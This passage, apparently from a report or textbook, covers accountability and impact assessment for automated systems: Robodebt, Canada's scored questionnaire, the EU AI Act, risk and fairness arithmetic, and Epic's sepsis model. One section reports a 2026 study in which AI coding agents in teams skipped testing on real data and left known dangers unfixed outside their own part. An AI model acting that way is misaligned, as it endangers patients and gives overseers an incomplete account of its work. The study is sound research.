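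The evidence that could settle this is hard to obtain. Workday says the data the applicants obtained contain no ages, and the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records because those records belong to the employers. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If the applicants win, Workday would be liable too, but the employers would still be answerable for their own hiring.

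### Robodebt had owners at every level

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed debts from people who had received welfare benefits. It was automated but not AI, because people wrote its central rule, which divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. A register of AI systems would therefore have left it out, but Canada's directive on automated decisions would cover a system like it.

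Benefits in Australia depend on income in each fortnight. The tax office records income over longer periods, often a whole year. Where the two sets of records disagreed and the person did not supply payslips, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100.

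- On actual income of $0, the person is entitled to $500 a fortnight.
- On averaged income of $1,000, the benefit falls by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450, to $50 a fortnight.
- The scheme therefore finds an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total.

The true debt is zero. Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never varies, but the income of people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year tends to vary a lot. In 2021 the Federal Court found that at least A$1.763 billion had been unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people.

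The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, examined who had known about the scheme's legal problems. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 said the law might need to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no change was needed. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects that finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, which she had called an oversight.

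The department had later chances to stop the scheme. In 2017 members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt, and the department neither appealed those rulings nor changed the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm sent draft advice that the practice was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. Some frontline staff also objected. The government did not stop relying on averages until November 2019, after advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser.

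Robodebt had named people with authority, competence and resources, including a minister, departmental heads and lawyers. Officials held the decisive information for almost five years. Naming an owner does not help much if the owner can avoid asking an awkward question, or if staff who know the answer expect trouble for giving it. An organisation could require lawyers and testers to send adverse findings to the owner in writing, and require the owner to record a decision on each. That would have made it harder for people at Robodebt to stay silent, though it would not have forced anyone to act lawfully.

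### When the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even though that person had only limited control over what happened. The operator then shields the system from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Her cases include Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to how the design of the automation had shaped what the pilots could see and do.

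The recruiter with the ranking tool is in a similar position. The employer can point to a human who made the final choice, even though somebody else bought the tool, set its criteria and decided how much time the recruiter would have. Elish objects that people assign the blame without asking whether any reviewer could have caught the error.

Supporters of named ownership reply that a register of senior owners prevents this. If the head of recruitment accepted the tool, its settings and its staffing in writing, an investigator can examine those decisions as well as the recruiter's. The register records who made the earlier choices before anyone has a reason to disown them. This works only if the named owner made those choices or could have changed them. Otherwise the blame merely moves from the recruiter to a middle manager who inherited the tool and has no budget to fix it.

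The person closest to the system may also deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Robodebt shifted the burden even further, onto benefit recipients. They had to explain the discrepancy by finding payslips that were sometimes years old, or repay money they did not owe. Naming senior staff in a register does little for recipients who have no workable way to challenge the result.

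### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Responsibility can also lapse between pieces of software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals on the test records, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

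Each team had one manager agent and eight coding agents, and each coding agent built one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data from the task, and less likely to fix a danger they had noticed if it was outside their own part.

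Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. Neither telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety nor telling agents to escalate concerns to the manager closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped on most models but unevenly. The most reliable arrangement, a safety lead plus a written statement of the system's safety requirements, brought the teams back to roughly the single agent's level.

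Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. However, the researchers used another AI model to label those behaviours and gave it each run's outcome beforehand, which could have biased the labels even though the model had to support them with quotations. On a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly. All the models came from one company, and the teams' programs were never used to treat real patients.

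The results fit the human cases quite well. Making everyone responsible was a weak arrangement, and a named lead worked better when it had both the authority to act and a clear statement of what to protect. But an AI agent serving as safety lead cannot be accountable or liable in the sense that matters to a patient, since nobody can sue it, discipline it or make it pay. A hospital using such a team would still need a human owner for the combined result, because eight register entries, one for each agent's part, could leave the finished program without an owner.

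## Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a documented study of the people an AI system may help or harm, how it may do so, and what the organisation will do about it. The organisation completes the assessment before an accountable person decides whether to use the system, and updates it as the system changes.

### How it differs from other checks

Four other exercises overlap with impact assessment, and organisations often confuse them.

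| Exercise | Question | Timing | Usual author | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom could the system affect, and how? | Before use, and again after changes | The deployer | Whoever decides whether to proceed; sometimes the public |
| Risk assessment | How likely and how severe is each harm, and is that acceptable? | Once someone has identified the harms | The deployer's risk staff | The system's owner |
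| Data protection impact assessment | What could the use of personal data do to people? | Before the organisation starts using the data | The organisation that decides how to use the data | Privacy staff; sometimes a regulator |
| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet a stated requirement? | Usually after use has begun | Someone independent of the project | Management, customers or a regulator |
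| Technical evaluation | How well does the system perform on a defined test? | Before release and after updates | The developer or a tester | Engineers and buyers |

If the employer's ranking tool places applicants with career gaps lower than others, a technical evaluation would measure the size of the effect. An impact assessment would identify the people affected, such as parents returning to work or applicants who have been ill, and describe what losing an interview would mean for them. A risk assessment would estimate how often this happens and compare the harm with the employer's risk tolerance. A data protection impact assessment would examine whether the employer needs to know the reason for a gap. Months later, an auditor might check whether the employer had made the changes it promised.

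The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to base their risk assessments on an earlier impact assessment. An organisation that skips the impact assessment will estimate the likelihood of only the harms it has already thought of.

### The procedure

Australian, US and Canadian guidance differ in detail, but together they give a fairly complete procedure. The steps for the ranking tool would be as follows.

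1. **Purpose and alternatives.** The employer writes down what the tool is for and compares it with the current process and with simpler options, such as a better application form. Vought requires US agencies to support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis. The Australian guidance adds the consequences of not using the system.
2. **Affected groups.** These include applicants, recruiters and people who might not apply because of the tool. The employer looks separately at groups that could fare worse than the average, such as disabled applicants.
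3. **Foreseeable misuse.** A recruiter might treat the ranking as a cut-off, or a manager might later use the scores to decide promotions.
4. **Benefits and harms for each group.** Most applicants may get a faster reply while those with career gaps lose their chance of an interview. A single total would hide this.
5. **Consultation.** The employer asks past applicants, disability organisations and unions what it has missed. The Australian guidance also tells organisations to give people the skills and tools they need to comment usefully.
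6. **Mitigation.** The employer might remove career gaps from the criteria, or have a recruiter read a random sample of low-ranked applications.
7. **Decision.** The accountable person approves the use, changes it or refuses it. In US agencies, a reviewer who did not help develop the system comments first, and the official who accepts the risk must see those comments and sign.
8. **Publication.** Canadian departments must publish the final results. The US minimum practices include no such duty.
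9. **Review.** The employer sets a date and a list of events that reopen the assessment, including a new group of applicants or an update that makes the old tests misleading.

Many organisations start at the sixth step, when they have already chosen a tool and have an assessment form to complete. The assessment can still improve the tool's settings at that point, but it is unlikely to lead anyone to choose the better application form.

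### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments call their scored questionnaire the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Secretariat is the department that sets rules for the rest of the federal administration. Scoring works like this:

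- The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
- The answers about mitigation add up to a score of at most 77.
- If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.
- The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: I up to 25%, II from 26% to 50%, III from 51% to 75%, and IV above that.

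The table below scores the applicant-ranking tool as if a federal department were using it. The maximum scores are Canada's, but the marks are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. The last column gives answers that would tend to raise the marks, taken from the questions in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Area | Maximum | Assumed mark | Answers that would raise it |
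|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 8 | Hiring tools attract scrutiny and lawsuits; applicants include disadvantaged groups |
| System | 17 | 7 | An outside company built and configured it |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | The method is a trade secret and hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | It concerns employment |
| Impact | 52 | 26 | The tool makes judgements; a wrongly overlooked applicant loses a job |
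| Data | 55 | 24 | It uses personal information, free text and training data from outside |
| Total | 169 | 75 | |

A score of 75 out of 169 is 44%, which is Level II. With 62 mitigation points, the tool gets a 15% deduction, which lowers its score to 63.75, or 38%, still Level II. To reach Level III, it would need a raw score of about 87 without the deduction or about 102 with it.

In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main duties at each level were these:

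| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | In plain language | In plain language, with published documentation | Same as Level III |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

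At Level II, an expert would review the ranking tool and applicants would learn that it was being used, but the department could let it reject people without a human decision. The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

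Questions about impact, including effects on rights, health and income, account for 52 of the 169 points, slightly fewer than questions about data. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every impact question would score only 31% from those answers, which is Level II. Real systems also get points from other questions, but a simple, well-documented system that could severely harm someone might still score lower than a complex, poorly documented system without that risk.

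Departments that do not know an answer must select the option with the fewest points, which also lowers the score. Under the 2025 revision, someone who is unsure whether the training data are biased can instead choose "unsure", but must explain why.

### A hiring tool that scored Level I

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat assessed its own planned pilot of Knockri, software that would score recorded interview answers from about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot lists the points for each answer, which total 33 for risk and 37 for mitigation. An earlier edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives the maximum scores that seem to have applied, 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation.

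- Before any deduction, the raw score is 33 ÷ 126 = 26%, which is Level II.
- The mitigation score is 37 ÷ 46 = 80.4%, just enough for the deduction.
- The final score is 33 × 0.85 = 28, and 28 ÷ 126 = 22%, which is Level I.

With one fewer mitigation point, the pilot would have stayed in Level II, which requires an outside expert's review and notice to candidates. The Secretariat earned single points for measures such as having a way to collect feedback from the system's users. Whether staff can give feedback seems to have little bearing on whether an expert should review a hiring tool.

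The Secretariat planned more protection than Level I required. A personnel adviser would review every candidate regardless of their score, and candidates could choose an in-person assessment or challenge the result. These measures may matter more to a candidate than the level does. But the directive would not have required the human review, so a later project at the same level could drop it.

### Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment

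Article 27 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some deployers to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
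- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes. It reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Unlike the procedure set out above, Article 27 does not require the deployer to weigh benefits, compare alternatives or consult anyone. A recital, which explains the Act but imposes no duties, suggests involving affected groups where appropriate.

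Two groups of deployers must carry out an assessment. The first is public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals. The second is any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, so it omits several uses that could do serious damage.

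| Deployer and use | Assessment under Article 27? |
|---|---|
| City council ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Private retailer ranking job applicants | No |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes |
| Private hospital sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes, if it provides a public service |
| Public hospital using an AI diagnostic device that is high-risk only under product law | No |
| Water company using AI as a safety component of the supply | No |

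An applicant rejected by a retailer loses as much as one rejected by a council. Distinguishing between public and private bodies would make some sense if fundamental rights were mainly claims against the state, but the drafters abandoned that idea when they included banks and insurers. Private employers make up a large share of the organisations left out.

The retailer will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one where the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. If the risk is still high after controls, the retailer must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It must also seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though it need not publish the results of the assessment. This covers much of what Article 27 would add, and Article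 27 lets deployers build on an existing data protection assessment. The gap is widest for medical devices and infrastructure, where the main protections are product testing and safety rules, which are not designed to find unequal treatment.

ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives organisations a method for assessing impact, whether or not the law requires an assessment. It contains guidance rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It treats assessment as a routine rather than a single document, and advises on when to begin, who should take part, who should approve the result and which uses are sensitive enough to need more scrutiny. It covers benefits and harms to individuals and society, and explains how to combine the work with privacy and human rights assessments. The retailer could use it to fill in the steps Article 27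 omits, but the standard does not oblige it to take them.

### Whether assessment prevents harm

Impact assessment is meant to help organisations prevent some harm by studying it in advance. This depends on assessors foreseeing the harm, hearing from the people affected and being able to stop the project. It also helps if someone outside the organisation reads the assessment. Nobody appears to have compared outcomes for people affected by similar systems with and without an assessment, so much of the evidence comes from the assessments themselves. These can reveal poor reasoning but rarely show whether anyone was harmed.

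#### Foreseeing the harm

In the Knockri assessment, the Secretariat answered that the decisions were not very high-stakes and would have little or no effect on candidates' economic interests. It reasoned that the number of job openings would stay the same whatever selection method it used, and that many candidates probably had jobs already. This is true of candidates as a group, but a candidate whom the software wrongly marks down loses a job to someone else, and the assessment is meant to identify that kind of harm.

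Other answers are also doubtful. The Secretariat said the system would not use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates talking about their work. It also said the system would make no assessments requiring judgement, although the system's purpose was to assess behaviour in place of a human interviewer. About six more risk points would have put the pilot in Level II even after the deduction.

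The same department's privacy staff and advisers gave a less reassuring assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations* lists nine risks for the pilot, including biased algorithms, inaccurate assessments, criteria that candidates might not understand and limited redress. In the algorithmic assessment, the Secretariat had called algorithmic bias a "minimal concern", largely on the basis of the supplier's documents. The privacy assessment did conclude that safeguards should reduce the privacy risks to a low or acceptable level. Still, people in the department could foresee the main harms, and the questionnaire's score did not reflect them.

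Defenders can argue that an assessment need not predict everything if it records assumptions that someone can test later. The Secretariat planned to compare Knockri's scores with human ratings and to look for differences between demographic groups, though only "where technically feasible". The revised questionnaire seems to be an improvement because it requires more explanation and includes a question about the effect of wrongly overlooking someone. A department could still answer "little to no impact", but it would have to justify that answer by the effect on that person rather than on the labour market.

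#### Hearing the people affected

The Secretariat's list of those it had consulted on the pilot included its lawyers, privacy office, personnel staff and technology office, as well as academics and international organisations, but not candidates or groups representing them. A disabled candidate might have warned that the software could misread an unusual way of speaking, a risk that is hard to detect from a supplier's average error rate.

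The 2025 questions require departments to state whether they consulted the people the system will affect most and those it will affect adversely, and to explain why if they did not. But consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs 62 to lower its risk score by 15%. A department that earned every point except those for consultation would have 67, so it could get the deduction without speaking to anyone outside the project.

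An employer does not know who its future applicants are, but it can consult past ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed a more demanding arrangement in *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), for companies seeking access to a planned national collection of medical images. Patients and members of the public would discuss each project's possible harms in a workshop, and a committee would consider the results before deciding whether to release the data. The paper did not test the effects of this design, which would give the committee the participants' views before it made its decision.

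#### Being able to stop the project

No score on Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment questionnaire prohibits a system. A higher impact level brings more duties and requires a more senior approver. Level I systems need no separate approval, while Level IV systems need approval from ministers, who could refuse. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to notify the regulator, but not to get its permission.

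US federal policy is stricter as written. Agencies must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, which include an impact assessment. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and small, temporary pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. A US agency could probably have run a pilot like the Canadian one without any impact assessment. Exempting pilots is defensible because they produce the evidence an assessment needs, but candidates in a hiring pilot are still applying for real jobs.

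Who conducts the assessment also affects whether it changes anything. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two US departments handled the privacy risks of putting radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess privacy. The Department of Homeland Security, which had a privacy office with its own expertise and standing, took the assessment much more seriously than the State Department did. Two cases cannot establish the cause, and privacy is only one kind of impact. But the comparison fits Robodebt, where lawyers identified the central problem before the scheme began but had no power to hold it back.

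Defenders of impact assessments argue that they should not be judged by whether they stop projects, since a good assessment mostly changes projects early. This is plausible but hard to check, because a published final assessment does not show what the project looked like beforehand. Canada requires departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, but they have to publish only the second version. Publishing both would show what had changed.

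#### Having an outside reader

Canada's publication rule is unusually useful. Because the Secretariat released each answer and its points, anyone can see how narrowly the Knockri pilot avoided Level II. A second published assessment, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in employment insurance work, also came out at Level I. That level requires neither peer review nor notice, so the only outside readers of these assessments are people who seek them out.

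Completed assessments have been hard to find. In the government's 2022 consultation on the directive, people inside and outside government asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to make assessments better and easier to find, and to examine whether the existing requirements worked. By late November 2025, the government had published an early version of a federal AI register, drawn partly from completed assessments. The Secretariat also has conflicting roles, because it maintains the questionnaire, oversees departments' compliance with it and, for the hiring pilot, filled it in.

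Under Article 27, by contrast, a regulator will receive every set of results, so each assessment will have at least one intended reader. The public will see less. Public bodies must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public for police and migration uses. A bank that assesses its credit model has no duty to publish anything, so a rejected borrower would have to rely on the regulator to notice if the bank had rated the loss of a loan as a minor impact.

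## Measuring risk before deployment

An impact assessment lists ways the employer's ranking tool could harm applicants, and the risk assessment then estimates the risk of each. A few hundred test cases are usually enough to roughly estimate the risk of a common harm, but they reveal very little about rare harms, which can be the worst ones in high-stakes uses.

### From hazard to residual risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. One hazard of the ranking tool is that it marks down career gaps, and the resulting harm is that qualified people never get an interview. With numbers invented for illustration, the assessment could go like this:

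1. The employer estimates the likelihood. A trial on 1,000 past applications suggests that the tool would wrongly reject 20 qualified people with career gaps.
2. It judges the severity. Each of these people loses the chance of a job, which is serious and hard to reverse.
3. It compares the estimate with its risk tolerance. If it had decided to accept at most five such rejections per 1,000 applicants, 20 is too many.
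4. It adds a control, which is a measure that makes the harm less likely or less severe. A recruiter now reads every low-ranked application that shows a career gap.
5. It measures again. If the recruiter rescues 16 of the 20, four wrongful rejections remain. This is the residual risk, and it is within the employer's tolerance.

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to reassess a risk after adding controls, and to plan how they will respond if the residual risk leads to harm. Reassessment is needed because a control may work less well than expected. If the recruiter is short of time and rescues only ten people, the residual risk is ten, twice what the employer had decided to accept.

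The Centre's guidance gives an organisation four options for handling a risk: reduce it, avoid it by dropping the use, accept it, or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. Insurance covers only the employer's losses, and the four applicants still lose their interviews. The guidance also assesses harm to applicants together with the employer's own legal, commercial and reputational risks. The employer should keep the two separate, because rejecting an applicant who never learns the reason may cost it nothing.

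### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Many organisations score risks instead of estimating them. They rate each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiply the two ratings, and deal with the highest-scoring risks first. The table below applies this method to a symptom chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a year, again with invented figures.

| Harm | Rate | Cases a year | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product |
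|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confusing answer makes the user ask again | 1 in 5 | 20,000 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| The chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to rest at home, and they die | 1 in 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The confusing answers get twice the score of five deaths a year because the method multiplies scores that are only ranks. The ranks show that a severity of 5 is worse than a severity of 2, but not by how much. Multiplying them treats a death as only two and a half times as bad as having to repeat a question.

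The lowest likelihood score also covers everything from uncommon to nearly impossible events. If the chatbot's advice killed one person every 20 years instead of five every year, the product of the scores would still be 5.

Scoring risks is quick and makes people discuss each harm, and a small firm may have no data for anything better. It is probably good enough for sorting the risks of a tool that drafts marketing emails. For a high-stakes use, an organisation can write down how many cases of each harm it expects, even as a wide range, and require the accountable person to look at any harm above a certain severity, however unlikely it seems.

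### Comparing groups of applicants

Suppose the employer runs the ranking tool on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. The tool shortlists 240 of the men, a selection rate of 40%, and 120 of the women, a rate of 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.75.

Under a rule of thumb from 1978 US federal guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a warning sign of discrimination. New York City's audit law for hiring tools uses the same kind of ratio. The tool fails the four-fifths test, but the ratio alone does not show how much of the gap could be due to chance, because a different batch of applicants would have produced somewhat different rates.

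The usual way to allow for chance is to calculate a 95% interval for the difference between the two rates. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from batch to batch, is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 600 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400), or about 3 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 10-point difference. The table repeats the calculation for an employer that tests a tenth as many applications.

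| | 1,000 applications | 100 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 240 of 600 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Women shortlisted | 120 of 400 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | 4 to 16 points | −9 to 29 points |
| Extra women needed to reach a ratio of 0.8 | 8 | 1 |

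In the larger test, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. In the smaller one, the interval includes both zero and a gap of 29 points, so the result is consistent with a tool that treats men and women alike, but also with a large disparity. The tool would have passed the four-fifths test if it had shortlisted one more woman. If an employer tests 100 applications and finds "no significant difference", this mostly shows that the sample was too small. With a million applications, even a trivial difference, such as 40% against 39%, is statistically significant. Employers therefore need to look at both the ratio and the interval.

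The selection-rate ratio, which compares the share of women shortlisted with the share of men, doesn't account for who was qualified. An employer testing a shortlisting tool on 1,000 applications could ask a panel of recruiters to judge the same applications without seeing the tool's output. Suppose the panel finds that 300 men were qualified, of whom the tool shortlisted 210 (70%), and that 200 women were qualified, of whom it shortlisted 100 (50%). The tool then overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men. If instead 150 women were qualified and the tool shortlisted 105, the rate is 70% for both sexes. The selection-rate ratio is 0.75 in both cases. The panel may also be biased, so its judgements are a reason to examine the ratio more closely, not a replacement for it.

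### How many tests a rare failure needs

Shortlisting happens often enough for an organisation to count cases in a test. Fatal advice from a symptom chatbot should be too rare for a test to catch, so the organisation has to work out how much evidence of safety a clean result provides.

If the chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

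- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that would allow in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But to show that its chatbot gives fatal advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, an organisation needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 in total. If a clinician spends five minutes checking each answer, 30,000 tests take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

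The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the conversations the chatbot will have in use. In practice, several things undermine this:

- Testers may produce 30,000 questions by rewording 300. If the chatbot handles each set of rewordings in the same way, they have learned little more than 300 tests would show, and the upper limit is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.
- Failures can share a cause. If an update makes the chatbot misread temperatures in Fahrenheit, it may fail in every conversation that mentions one, and the tests run before the update give no warning.
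- Developers may fix the failures they find and run the same tests again. A clean second run shows that the fixes work on those questions.
- Staff who write test questions tend to describe symptoms clearly. A frightened person typing on a phone may not.

The people marking the answers matter too. If they notice only half of the dangerous ones, the upper limit doubles to about 6/n.

Few deployers have the resources to run tests on this scale, so a high-stakes use needs protection that does not depend on the model being right. The organisation could add a fixed rule that shows the emergency number to anyone who mentions chest pain, whatever the model would have answered. Because the rule is ordinary software, testers can check it much more thoroughly than the model.

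### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

A supplier with many customers can run far more tests than any one of them, but its results may not hold in a particular workplace. US hospitals found this with a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis needs urgent treatment, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research in which each hour's delay was associated with a 4% increase in deaths.

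Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

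The researchers' main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

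One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's accuracy figure differed from theirs because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital reading Epic's figure would have had no reason to suspect that Epic's definition of sepsis differed from its own doctors' definition.

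Results for the same model also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), outside researchers measured AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

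| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time were about right. But a hospital could not have used those figures to decide where to set its alerts. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

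Part of the variation comes from how common the condition is among each hospital's patients. In a hospital where 35 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, a model that catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 6% of other patients would flag 21 patients with sepsis and 58 without it, so about one alert in four would be correct. Where only 18 in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same model would flag 11 patients with it and 59 without it, and about one alert in six would be correct. A hiring tool has the same problem when the share of qualified applicants differs widely between employers.

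Hospital routines also differ. Epic advises against relying on the second version in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers excluded these cases from their accuracy figures, so the figures do not cover some patients whom hospitals must still treat.

The 2026 study may also overstate the model's performance. Its definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the number of sepsis cases did not rise after the new version arrived. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

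By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### How many hospitals check for themselves

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals using them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. The hospitals ran these checks on their own data, and Healthcare Dive reported that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have run them. Patients at poorer hospitals were therefore less protected from a model that works badly for people like them.

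A government analysis a year later reported much better figures, but they include hospitals that had checked only a few of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

| Type of check | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
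|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that checked all or most of their models, so the two analyses probably agree. Hardly any more hospitals checked their models in 2024 than in 2023, but those that did covered more of them.

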